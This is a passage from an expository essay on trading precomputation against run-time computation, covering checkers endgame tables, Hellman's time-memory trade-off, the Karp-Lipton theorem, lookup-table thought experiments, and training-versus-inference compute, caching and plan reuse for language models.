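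They also kept only the top of the resulting proof, about 10 million positions. Saving every line down to the endgame tables would have taken many tens of terabytes, which they didn't have. When a user follows the proof past its stored part, the program searches again, which takes about two minutes. Schaeffer and colleagues compared this combination with using only storage or only search:

| Method | Stored entries | Positions searched |
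|---|---|---|
| Table of all positions | 5 × 10²⁰ | none |
| Endgame tables and search | 3.9 × 10¹³ | about 10¹⁴ |
| Search only | none | about 10²¹ |

The combination stores about ten million times fewer entries than the full table and searches about ten million times fewer positions than search alone. The reduction in search is probably larger than that, because the figure for search alone rests on assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic. The figure of 10¹⁴ for the combined search excludes the work of building the endgame tables. Each stored ending saves so much searching because many lines of play lead to it, and the search can stop whenever it gets there.

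The solution that takes less compute also contains less information than a full table would. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not contain the winning reply, because Schaeffer and colleagues only had to show that the program never does worse than a draw.

### Memoization

A program can also cache results within a single computation, so that it solves each subproblem only once. Programmers call this memoization. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, each number is the sum of the two before it. A program that follows this definition literally to find the fortieth number makes about 331 million calls to itself, because it keeps recomputing the same earlier numbers. With memoization, it computes and stores 41 values, including the two starting ones.

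Chess programs memoize positions that they can reach by different orders of moves. White's 20 possible first moves and Black's 20 replies lead to 400 different positions, but from the third half-move on, Kryukov notes, there are fewer positions than sequences of moves. Memoization saves work only to the extent that subproblems repeat, and when none do, it uses memory without any benefit.

### Hellman's trade-off

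In code-breaking, almost nothing repeats. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys, and an attacker has the encrypted form of one particular message under a victim's key. The attacker can try all N keys, or can encrypt the message under every key in advance and store the results in a table of N entries. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, found a method between the two.

Let f(K) be the message encrypted with key K and then shortened to the length of a key, so that the result can itself serve as a key. In advance, the attacker picks a key at random and applies f repeatedly to form a chain, such as

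17 → 52 → 8 → 91 → 34,

and stores only the two ends, 17 and 34. Later the attacker intercepts the value 8 and wants the key that produced it. Applying f gives 91 and then 34, which is a stored endpoint. The attacker returns to the start of that chain, 17, and applies f until 8 appears. The key just before it, 52, is the answer. The two stored numbers thus cover the whole chain, and the attacker recomputes the middle when necessary.

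Longer chains would save more memory, but chains that reach the same value merge and cover the same keys from then on. With m chains of t steps each, Hellman showed that there is little to gain from going beyond mt² = N. At that point one table covers roughly mt keys, or a fraction 1/t of the total, so the attacker needs about t tables, each with a different way of shortening the encrypted message. Altogether they hold M = mt entries, and searching them takes T = t² operations. Therefore

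TM² = t² × (mt)² = (mt²)² = N².

Building the tables takes about N operations, as much as one complete search through the keys. For N = 10¹², ignoring constant factors, the options are:

| Entries stored, M | Operations to find a key, T |
|---|---|
| None (try every key) | 10¹² |
| 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| 10¹² (full table) | 1 |

Between storing a full table and trying every key, ten times the storage cuts the work by a factor of a hundred. With 10⁸ entries, the attacker needs 1/10,000 of the full table's storage and finds each key with 1/10,000 of the work of trying every key. Below 10⁶ entries, the method is no better than trying every key.

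Hellman's method misses some keys. In his small test on a cipher reduced to 1,024 keys, 20 tables covered 81.3 percent of them. For DES, the American encryption standard of the time, Hellman designed a machine costing about $4 million that would take a year to compute the tables and then find 100 keys a day. He estimated the cost at around $10 per key, compared with $5,000 for exhaustive search.

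People later used a variant called a rainbow table to crack passwords. *Dynamic and Optimal Function Inversion in the Small-Time Regime* (Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul, 2026) describes these attacks as one of the reasons for "salting", where a system adds a random value to each password before scrambling it. Each salt creates a different function, so a table built for one salt is useless for another. If attackers can't predict the salt and there are too many possible salts to prepare for, they can't start the work until they know the salt.

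Nobody knows how far an attacker could improve on Hellman's method. Andrew Yao proved in 1990 that an attacker with M entries needs at least about N/M operations, which for 10⁸ entries is 10⁴, compared with 10⁸ for Hellman's method. Kuszmaul and Kuszmaul reach Yao's limit, but only when they shrink the full table by a small factor. Hellman's analysis assumes that f behaves like a random function. For the hardest functions, the best general method, by Amos Fiat and Moni Naor, guarantees only TM³ = N³, so an attacker with 10⁹ entries needs 10⁹ operations, compared with 10⁶ under Hellman's analysis.

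### What theory says about advice

*Function Inversion Reporting* (Dinur, Golovnev and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored result of such preprocessing an "advice string". Complexity theorists use the same idea to study whether a modest amount of stored advice could make hard problems easy in general.

If a problem's questions are strings of n bits with yes-or-no answers, a full table has 2ⁿ entries, about 10³⁰ for n = 100. Polynomial-size advice is far smaller, because its length can grow only as some fixed power of n. If that power is n³, the advice is a million bits long for n = 100. The program gets one advice string for each length n and has to use it for every question of that length. P/poly is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with such advice.

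P/poly describes precomputation with limited storage, because its definition limits the length of the advice but not how it is produced. The advice could take a trillion years to compute, or even be something that no program can compute.

NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. In 3SAT, for example, the proof is a set of true/false values that meets every condition on a list, and finding one may take a long search. If NP were contained in P/poly, someone could in principle do the long computation once for each input length and store the result in a short string, which a program could then use to solve any instance of that length quickly.

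In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved what is now called the Karp-Lipton theorem: if NP is contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hierarchy is a series of classes that begins with P and NP. A problem in NP is to decide whether there is a y that meets some condition. At the next level, the problem is to decide whether there is a y such that every z meets a condition. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "every", much as solving a chess problem means deciding whether White has a move such that for every reply White has another move, and so on. If the hierarchy collapses to its second level, the levels above it contain no additional problems.

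The proof starts with a statement of the form "for every x there is a y that works". With good advice for NP problems, a program could quickly find such a y for any x, one bit at a time. The statement is then equivalent to "there is an advice string with which, for every x, the program finds a y that works". Bad advice can't make a false statement look true, because the program checks each y. The new statement begins with "there is" instead of "for every", and swapping the order this way is enough to shorten any longer chain of alternations to two.

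Most complexity theorists expect each alternation to add computational power, so they take the theorem as strong evidence that no short advice can replace search on all NP problems. But the theorem concerns only the hardest questions of each length and how work and storage grow with n. A problem can have some very hard cases and still be easy in nearly all the cases that arise in practice. The theorem also doesn't rule out large reductions in work. For an n-bit key, Hellman's method can reduce the work from 2ⁿ to 2^(2n/3) operations, which is a factor of about 10,000 for a 40-bit key. However, both the work and the storage remain exponential, so the method doesn't put the problem in P/poly.

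For a cipher to be secure, typical keys must be hard to find, which is a stronger requirement than having some hard cases. According to Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances now bring most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while codes remain unbreakable. That is compatible with Karp and Lipton's theorem, because the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary scheduling or proof-finding problems are among the hard cases.

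A major result of 2026 bears on this question without settling it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Anthropic released a computer-checked proof in November that VP ≠ VNP. The proof shows that no polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply numbers can compute the permanent, a certain sum of products of the entries in a table of numbers. This holds even with unlimited time to design the circuit for each size of table, so it is a proven limit on precomputation.

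But ordinary programs can also work on the individual bits of a number, and limits on arithmetic circuits don't automatically apply to them. The same blog makes this point about matrix multiplication. There is now a proof that arithmetic circuits for this problem need at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, but there is no such proof for Boolean circuits, which work on bits. Whether NP is contained in P/poly is still open.

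### A response for every situation

In the 1980s, researchers in AI planning argued about whether a robot should carry a table of responses. A conventional plan is a sequence of actions from a known starting point, and it may fail as soon as something unexpected happens. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed a plan that specifies an action for every situation the robot might be in. If someone knocks over a stack of blocks, the robot finds the action for the new situation and continues. Schoppers's planner worked backward from the goal, as the builder of an endgame table does.

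Matthew Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989) that universal plans, which store an action for every possible situation, would be too large. If 50 facts about the world can each be true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ situations, about 10¹⁵, and every additional fact doubles the number. Almost all such plans have no description much shorter than the full table. With two possible actions per situation, there are 2 to the power 10¹⁵ different plans, but descriptions of a billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power 10⁹ of them.

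Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) that useful plans are not arbitrary. A single rule, such as clearing a block before lifting it, covers a huge number of situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), took up a problem Ginsberg had posed as hard, stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman's program Blockhead solved it without an entry for each arrangement. A simulated visual system found the blocks that mattered at each moment, so the part that chose actions had only a few cases to distinguish.

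Ginsberg's count shows that most plans are incompressible, but most plans are also of no use to anyone. One compact solution for stacking blocks, though, is little evidence about harder domains. Peter Jonsson, Patrik Haslum and Christer Bäckström made the objection more precise in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). They showed that universal plans of polynomial size that also run in polynomial time can't be complete, even in a weak sense, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Without the limit on size, a full table would do, and without the limit on time, the robot could plan from scratch in each situation. Their result, like Karp and Lipton's, covers planning problems in general, so a particular robot's job may still have a compact plan.

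### The machine that converses from a table

The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour. Programmers have already listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. After each of the judge's messages, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

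Such a machine could converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so a test of conversation alone cannot define intelligence.

Block argued that the table does not think, but his example suggests that creating it required thought, since the programmers had to decide which of an enormous number of replies made sense. Similarly, a chess program can read a move from an endgame table without deliberating during the game only because the builder compared the moves beforehand.

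In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, asked what would have produced a giant lookup table (GLUT) that reproduces everything a human brain would do in response to any input. He compared this to hearing sensible talk from a phone, which leads the listener to look for the person at the other end rather than conclude that the phone is conscious or that no conscious being is involved. If the table's makers filled it by simulating a brain's response to every input, the thinking took place in those simulations. Chance is not a serious alternative, because even a table of only a thousand replies, each with a one-in-ten chance of being sensible, would come out entirely sensible once in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries.

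The answer to Yudkowsky's question is less obvious for some other tables. Retrograde analysis produces perfect chess moves by applying a simple rule to every position, without anything like a player's judgement. A good table is therefore evidence of a lot of earlier computation, but that computation need not resemble the thinking of a person who gives the same answers. But nobody knows a simple rule that picks out sensible replies for conversation.

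In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the number of entries in the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If the judge has ten sensible choices for each word, 80 words allow 10⁸⁰ different inputs, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. People type far more than 80 words in an hour, so a real machine that gets through an hour-long conversation can't be using a complete table and must produce its replies in some much more compact way. Aaronson suggests that this difference between polynomial and exponential size might help explain why people deny that the table understands anything.

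Block had considered the objection that the table would be too large. He answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because the argument is about what the word "intelligence" means. That answer is enough to challenge a definition of intelligence, but it is much less help to someone who wants to know whether an actual machine might be reading from a table. Aaronson's argument rules out a complete table, although it doesn't prove that the compact alternative thinks. A machine could still store replies to the most common opening remarks, as chess programs store openings. But after 20 words from the judge there would be 10²⁰ possible inputs, and the machine would have to work out a reply to nearly all of them.

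## When it pays to compute in advance

A table of every possible conversation is out of reach, but smaller preparations are affordable, and they are worth making if they save more than they cost. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions about a long product manual. The model can reread the manual for every question, or the company can pay once for a set of notes that make each answer cheaper. If the notes cost P and save s on each of n later questions, they pay for themselves when

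P < n × s.

If they cost $40 and cut the cost of an answer from 25 cents to 5, the company breaks even after 200 questions.

Storing the notes also costs money, and they become useless when the manual changes. With u questions a day, a storage cost of h per day and L days until the next change, the condition becomes

P < L × (u × s − h).

At ten questions a day and 50 cents a day for storage, the notes save $1.50 a day after storage and take 27 days to pay for themselves. If the manual changes every two weeks, the notes go out of date before then. At two questions a day, storage costs more than the notes save.

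The company could go further and prepare finished answers, but customers may never ask for them. Preparing an answer takes about as much computation as working it out on demand, so preparing answers saves computation only if each one is used more than once on average. A cache avoids this risk by saving an answer only after a customer first asks for it. That customer still has to wait, so a company that cares about speed may prepare answers even when this takes more computation in total.

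### How much to spend on training

Training is also a one-time cost that makes later answers cheaper, but the developer can choose how large to make it. Ege Erdil worked out the cheapest choice for Epoch AI. Suppose β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of inference compute at equal performance. The developer spends T on training and I on all the inference over the model's life. Moving along the equal-performance curve by a step t changes the total to

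10^(βt) × T + 10^(−αt) × I.

If T and I are already the cheapest pair, a tiny step in either direction can't lower the total, so its slope at t = 0 must be zero. The slope there is proportional to βT − αI, which gives βT = αI. Training's share of the total is therefore

T/(T + I) = α/(α + β).

In one of Erdil's examples, an extra order of magnitude of training compute replaces two orders of magnitude of inference compute, and each starts at 150 zettaFLOP (1.5 × 10²³ FLOP). Raising training compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude, to 189 zettaFLOP, lets the developer cut inference compute by 0.2 orders, to 95 zettaFLOP. The total falls from 300 to about 283 zettaFLOP with no loss of performance. Training now takes two-thirds of the total, which matches the formula, and a further shift in either direction would raise the total.

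In Hex, where Jones found that ten times the training replaces a factor of 15 in search, α is 1.18 and β is 1. The split that minimizes total compute puts about 54 percent into training. That share would be a third at an exchange rate of 0.5 and two-thirds at a rate of 2, so training and inference compute stay fairly close for most of the rates researchers have measured. One would be ten times the other only at a rate of 10 or 0.1.

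The right amount of training depends on how much people will use the program. For a Hex program with 10¹⁶ FLOP of training and 3 × 10⁷ FLOP of search per move, this split uses the least total compute if the program will make about 280 million moves. If it will make ten times as many, the developer should train it 2.9 times as much and search 3.5 times less on each move. Total compute then rises only 2.9 times, because every move benefits from the same training.

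In another analysis, Epoch AI applies this to the total output of a stock of chips. If the exchange rate is 1, doubling both training and inference compute quadruples output, since the developer can run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient. This scaling can't continue forever, because every token takes some minimum amount of computation to produce.

Erdil's formula requires the exchange rate to hold only near the developer's actual choice. It also assumes that the developer knows the demand in advance and that a FLOP costs the same at both stages. But later computation tends to be cheaper because chips improve, and memory speed may limit inference more than training. Erdil expects training and inference compute to remain roughly comparable despite these complications. A statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allows a rough check. He said that the company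 generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. If training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much compute as generating that year's output. This is weak support, because the figures come from one company and OpenAI could have reached that balance for other reasons.

The formula fails when demand is so high or so low that training and search can no longer substitute for each other. If demand for the Hex program rose about 2,200-fold, the search size that minimises total compute would shrink from 64 nodes to one, the minimum. Beyond that point, inference compute grows in proportion to demand, and training's share of the total falls toward zero. When demand is very low, the formula gives a huge search with a network too poorly trained to guide it, so the developer has to train the network for longer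 than the formula's result.

### Smaller models trained for longer

For language models, the usual way to move compute from inference into training is overtraining. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind modelled a language model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, as

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. For a given amount of training compute, they found that the loss is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained in this way.

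The ratio ignores the cost of using the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss instead and looked for the N and D that minimise

6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use).

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer can reach the same loss and cuts total compute by 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 percent. The smaller model saves 1.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token processed, or 2.4 × 10²² over 2 trillion tokens, so the longer training must take about 0.7 × 10²² extra. By the break-even rule, the smaller model uses less compute in total after about 600 billion tokens.

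The best model size shrinks further as expected demand grows. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, Sardana and colleagues recommend training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data, which reduces total compute by 28 percent. But the developer has to choose the size before knowing the demand, and if few people use the model, the compute saved at inference won't make up for the longer training.

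They also trained 47 models with between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter to see whether small models stop improving. Even the longest run, on a model with 150 million parameters, showed no plateau. However, extra data helped less at these extremes than a formula fit only to ordinary training runs predicts. The savings estimates above use Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, so they may be too high.

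Developers already train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Qwen2-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) puts at about 1,200 times that amount. The supply of useful text limits how much further developers can go.

Sardana and colleagues' calculation doesn't cover a model that samples many answers to each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, adds this with what it calls Train-to-Test scaling laws. The developer has two budgets:

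- training: 6ND can't exceed a fixed amount
- inference: 2Nk, the compute for k samples, can't exceed another fixed amount

The loss gets a new term that shrinks as the number of samples grows:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᶜ.

Here L measures how unlikely the model is to find the right answer in k tries. Halving the model size N while keeping both budgets fixed doubles the training data and the number of samples. This worsens the A term but improves the B and G terms, so sampling adds a second reason to choose a small model. The inference budget applies to each question, so sampling can make a smaller model the better choice even if few people will use it.

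A second version of the laws predicts pass@k directly. It has to allow for some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model always fails on half the questions and has a 20 percent chance of solving each of the others on any one try. Its average success rate is 10 percent. Putting that average into the pass@k formula gives 65 percent for ten tries, but the true figure is 45 percent. The researchers therefore estimate how success rates vary across questions and how that spread changes with training.

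The researchers fitted both versions to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They took 85 from an earlier study and trained the other 21 themselves, well past the usual ratio. Under both versions, the optimal models were much smaller and trained for much longer than under the Chinchilla rule. When the researchers fitted the laws to only the 85 earlier models, the predictions for the overtrained ones were off by 2.8 percent for the first version and 8.4 percent for the second. Both versions' predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

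The best overtrained model also beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tests at equal budgets. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9 percent, while a Chinchilla-style model with 455 million scored 27.3 percent. By the budget formulas, the small model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 samples per question, and the large one had about 21 tokens per parameter and two samples. On five other tests, the Chinchilla-style model had 901 million parameters and only about 5 training tokens per parameter and one sample, so those comparisons are weaker evidence against the 20-token rule.

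The advantage remained after fine-tuning on three of the tests, although the recommended amount of overtraining was smaller, probably because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. All the models are tiny by current standards, and some of their scores were close to zero, such as 0.14 versus 0.07 percent on a set of easy science questions. The pass@k scores also assume a perfect checker, so a user without a reliable one has less reason to prefer the small model.

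### Working before the question arrives

A system often has much of the material for an answer before anyone asks the question. A coding assistant, for instance, has the code and may be idle while the programmer reads it. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models use this time to draw inferences from the material and rewrite it in a more useful form. The model then received the rewritten version with the question and could answer with less reasoning.

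Researchers tested advance computation by splitting mathematics problems in two, so that the model could prepare notes on the background information before seeing the question. For example, it might first read how many blocks, stuffed animals and action figures are in a child's toy collection, and later learn which total to find. On both school-level and AIME competition problems, the prepared model needed about a fifth as many tokens after seeing the question to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13 percent on the school problems and 18 percent on AIME. But ten parallel sets of notes generally did worse than five, and OpenAI's o1 model gained little from preparation.

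When models could reason long enough after seeing the question, those given the original school problems did slightly better than those given the notes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the notes contained distracting material. In a test on software changes that affected several files, preparation reduced the reasoning needed after the question by a factor of only about 1.5 at low budgets, and ordinary reasoning was again better at high budgets.

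When ten questions shared the same material, preparation reduced the average cost per question by up to 2.5 times. This figure counts each token generated after the question as ten times as expensive as one generated before, because running a model for fast responses can cost about ten times as much. An invented example shows how much the price matters. Say the model needs 1,000 tokens per question without notes and 200 with them, and the notes take 20,000 tokens to prepare. For ten questions:

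| | Tokens before | Tokens after | Total tokens | Cost at tenfold price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without notes | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| With notes | 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 | 40,000 |

Preparation cuts the cost of the answers by a factor of 2.5 but more than doubles the number of tokens. If all tokens had the same price, the company would need more than 25 questions to break even. Preparation can therefore save money or waiting time without saving computation.

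Preparation also helps less when the questions are hard to predict. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how probable each question was given the material, then sorted the questions into five groups by predictability. Preparation helped most in the most predictable group. But the predictable questions were also much simpler, so difficulty may explain some of the difference.

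A toy example by Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, shows what a system can do when it doesn't know the question. Four pieces of text arrive one second apart, and the answer is due half a second after the text ends. If the question comes first, the system can count only what it needs, using 1.25 seconds of processing in all. If the question comes last, it can wait, index everything or guess the question:

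| Method | Processing time | On time? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the question | 1.25 s | No |
| Index everything | 3.25 s | Yes |
| Guess the question correctly | 1.75 s | Yes |
| Guess wrongly and start again | 2.75 s | No |

If guesses are correct 60 percent of the time, guessing uses about a third less processing on average than the full index but misses the deadline the other 40 percent of the time. The full index is better if the system has enough processing capacity for it and a late answer is worthless.

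New information can also make earlier work wrong. If each note records the facts it depends on, the system can delete only the notes that a correction affects. But a summary may rely on a false statement without recording that it does, and Zhang points out that deleting the original statement doesn't remove its influence. The system may then have to rebuild the summary, which uses up some of the time saved by computing it in advance.

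### Prompt caches and trained caches

A language model has to process a document before it can answer a question about it. For each token, every layer computes a "key" and a "value", lists of numbers that the attention step uses when the model processes later tokens. These depend only on the text up to that point, so they are the same for any two requests that begin with the same document. The server can store them in a prompt cache, also called a context cache, after the first request and load them for the second instead of computing them again.

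For a model with 70 billion parameters, reading 50,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention, which is a hundred times as much as writing a 500-token answer. A prompt cache removes nearly all of that reading work from every request after the first. It doesn't make the model more capable, because it stores the same values the model would have computed anyway. The model still has to generate the answer, which includes computing attention over the stored text for each new token.

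A cache can be reused only if the text matches exactly, and a change near the beginning makes everything stored after it unusable. A different model generally can't use the cache either. The cache is also large. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text.

Eyuboglu and colleagues' remedy is to train a much smaller cache for each collection of text. The model generates questions and answers about the text. Training then adjusts the keys and values in the small cache, without changing the model's parameters, until the model responds almost as it would with the full text. These trained caches, called cartridges, matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory on average. When the researchers trained a cache only to predict the text, the model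 could recite it but did badly on other kinds of question.

Training a good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about half an hour on eight H100 graphics processors, or four processor-hours. If the cartridge saved two processor-seconds per question, it would make up for its training time after 7,200 questions. A cartridge is an approximation that can lose information, unlike a prompt cache, but it can also let the model use a text too long to read at once. One cartridge covered a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with few speakers, for a model that could read only 128,000 tokens. The model translated better with the cartridge than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book.

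A single cartridge for a large collection is hard to update, because changing one document means training the whole cache again. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, trained one cartridge per document instead. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about 20 patients' medical records:

| How they trained the cartridges | Accuracy with the right record loaded | Accuracy with all 20 loaded |
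|---|---|---|
| Separately | 73.6% | 26.0% |
| Together, up to 10 at a time | 78.9% | 56.4% |
| Together, up to 20 at a time | 79.0% | 77.8% |

The model scored 37.5 percent with no record, so loading 20 separately trained cartridges was worse than loading nothing. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found that separately trained cartridges could work together, but they combined only two at a time. Joint training largely solves the problem, but each document's cache must then be trained alongside the others.

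With the full text of the right record, the model scored 87.4 percent, so even the best cartridges lost some accuracy. The loss depends heavily on the material. Compressing technical support notes a hundredfold did not lower accuracy. On questions about company accounts, accuracy fell from 66.8 percent with the text to 62.7 percent at twofold compression and 23.0 percent at a hundredfold. Storage remains substantial, at about 141 megabytes per 1,000 cached tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model. *Cartridges++* (2026) reports that a loaded cartridge can also interfere with answers to questions unrelated to its text.

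### Saving plans and programs

A server can also save whole answers and return them when a similar question comes up, which is called semantic caching. This avoids running the model, but it often fails for agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. For example, two identical requests to summarise a dataset may need different answers because the dataset has changed in between.

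The plan may still be reusable. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) had a large model plan each new kind of task. They removed names and numbers from the successful plans and saved each plan under a keyword. When a later task had the same keyword, a small model filled in the details. This cut costs by 50 percent on average and kept 96.6 percent of the accuracy of always using the large model.

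The result for questions about company finances shows the break-even rule at work. If no plan was ever reused, the cache added 5 cents to a bill of about $4 for 100 questions. Each reuse saved between 4 and 5 cents, so a couple of reuses covered the cost. The results also depended on how closely the keywords had to match:

| Required similarity of keywords | Plans reused | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
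| Exact match | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Above 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Above 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

Looser matching saves money but sometimes applies the wrong plan. Even with exact matching, accuracy was below the 92 percent that Zhang and colleagues measured when the cache could hold only one plan and almost never reused it. The break-even rule should count these errors against the savings from reuse.

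A model still has to process a written plan every time it is used. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents turn repeated routines into code that runs without further reasoning. After every ten attempts, a coding agent examined the records for repeated steps and failures and revised a shared library of functions. In BabyAI, a simulated world where an agent finds and collects objects, this cut the tokens written per attempt to about an eighth, and success rose from about 67 percent to nearly 100 percent. The token count covers only the test attempts and leaves out the coding agent's twenty reviews.

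When the tasks changed from electricity experiments to classifying objects, most of the saving disappeared until the agent had learned new routines. It eventually had about 40 functions and could still do the old tasks, with a loss of 3.3 percentage points. A rival method that only added functions accumulated about 160, and its cost on the old tasks rose by 40.6 percent. An agent has to read the list of available functions before it can choose one, so unused functions give it more to read every time. Huang and colleagues mostly used one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and couldn't afford to test the strongest ones.

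Other 2026 results are mixed. In *RoboRSI* (2026), saved code raised a simulated robot's success rate from 21.5 to 29.0 percent and cut the median number of tokens by 29.4 percent. Coding agents in *Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) did better with saved skills but used 593,000 tokens per task, compared with 489,000 without them. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) limits its notes to short facts about the working environment, because reading them uses tokens on every turn, and saves 16 to 21 percent on a series of web-programming tasks.

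Saved work also helps mainly with tasks that the system has already solved. *Learning by Doing* (2026) gave agents instructions drawn from another agent's successful runs. The instructions raised the success rate by 17.0 percentage points on tasks that the first agent had solved in all four attempts, but by only 0.6 points on tasks it had never solved.

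## What a limit on thinking at run time restricts

A run-time limit caps or charges for the computation a system may use after it receives a question. Chess clocks work this way, and so would a rule that a language model must answer within 1,000 tokens. Notes, caches and longer training all weaken such a limit, because they let the system do part of the work before the question arrives. The argument that they weaken it a lot has four premises:

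1. The quality of a decision depends on the computation behind it, whenever that computation takes place.
2. A run-time limit counts only the computation after the question arrives.
3. A system can store earlier results where the steps it is still allowed can read them.
4. Enough of the questions are foreseeable for the earlier results to be useful.

If all four are true, a run-time limit changes where deliberation happens more than it changes how good the decisions are. Each is true of only some systems and problems.

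### Testing the premises

Computation done in advance has to cover many possible questions, while computation done at run time goes entirely to the one that came up. Making up for a run-time limit can therefore take much more training compute, even though the earlier chess example supports the claim that timing doesn't matter, since the program with a table plays the same move as the program that searches. If the exchange rate is r, a cap that cuts inference compute a hundredfold takes 2/r orders of magnitude of extra training to undo. At Jones's rate for Hex, that is about 50 times the training. At a rate of 2 it is ten times, and at 0.5 it is 10,000 times, which few developers could afford. So a run-time limit restricts results most where a little extra inference compute would have replaced a lot of training compute.

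The wording of the limit determines whether it counts only the work done after a question arrives. If a system may use 1,000 tokens per question but can keep notes, a user who asks fifty questions in a row about the same problem gets 50,000 tokens of reasoning. Wu and colleagues' method of summarising and starting again works in much the same way. An agent that works on a project for a week may receive only one question. To close these gaps, a rule would have to cover work between questions or make the system delete its notes.

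When compute at run time is limited, stored results are useful only if reading them takes little compute. A program can find one entry among a trillion sorted ones in about 40 comparisons, but an ordinary neural network uses all its parameters for every token. A cap of 7 × 10¹³ FLOP allows a 70-billion-parameter model about 500 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model about 5,000. The cap therefore limits how much training a developer can usefully store in parameters, although mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit. Reading a table takes little compute at any size, but no table could be large enough to cover all of chess.

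A developer rarely needs to predict the exact wording of a question, only the kind of question. Sometimes even that isn't possible. A question about a bug in code that someone wrote this morning depends on information that didn't exist during training. Opponents can also choose questions to defeat preparation, as when a system adds a random salt to each password.

Averages can hide these failures. Suppose 95 percent of questions are familiar, and a prepared system gets 92 percent of them right without further thought but only 12 percent of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall score is 88 percent. A developer would conclude from this score that the run-time limit does little harm, which is true unless the unfamiliar questions are the important ones.

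A limit can also restrict a solver when a problem needs many steps that each depend on the one before. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used such a problem to design time-lock puzzles, which nobody should be able to solve until a set time has passed. The solver squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number n, and repeats this perhaps trillions of times. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't have the factors of n must do the squarings in order, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one.

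However, anyone who knew n and the starting number early enough could do the squarings beforehand and store the answer. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't by itself prevent precomputation. A program can play the 1,034-half-move win in the seven-piece chess tables because the builders could list every starting position. Precomputation fails when the chain is long and there are too many possible starting points to work through in advance.

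### How theories of agents count preparation

Several theories of rational agents take the cost of computation seriously but differ over whose computation they count. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one standard, bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine. For a machine M, a class of environments E and a measure of success U, the best program is

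l* = the program l, among those M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E, U),

where V is the expected success of l when it runs on M. A program that thinks for too long scores badly, because the environment changes while it is thinking.

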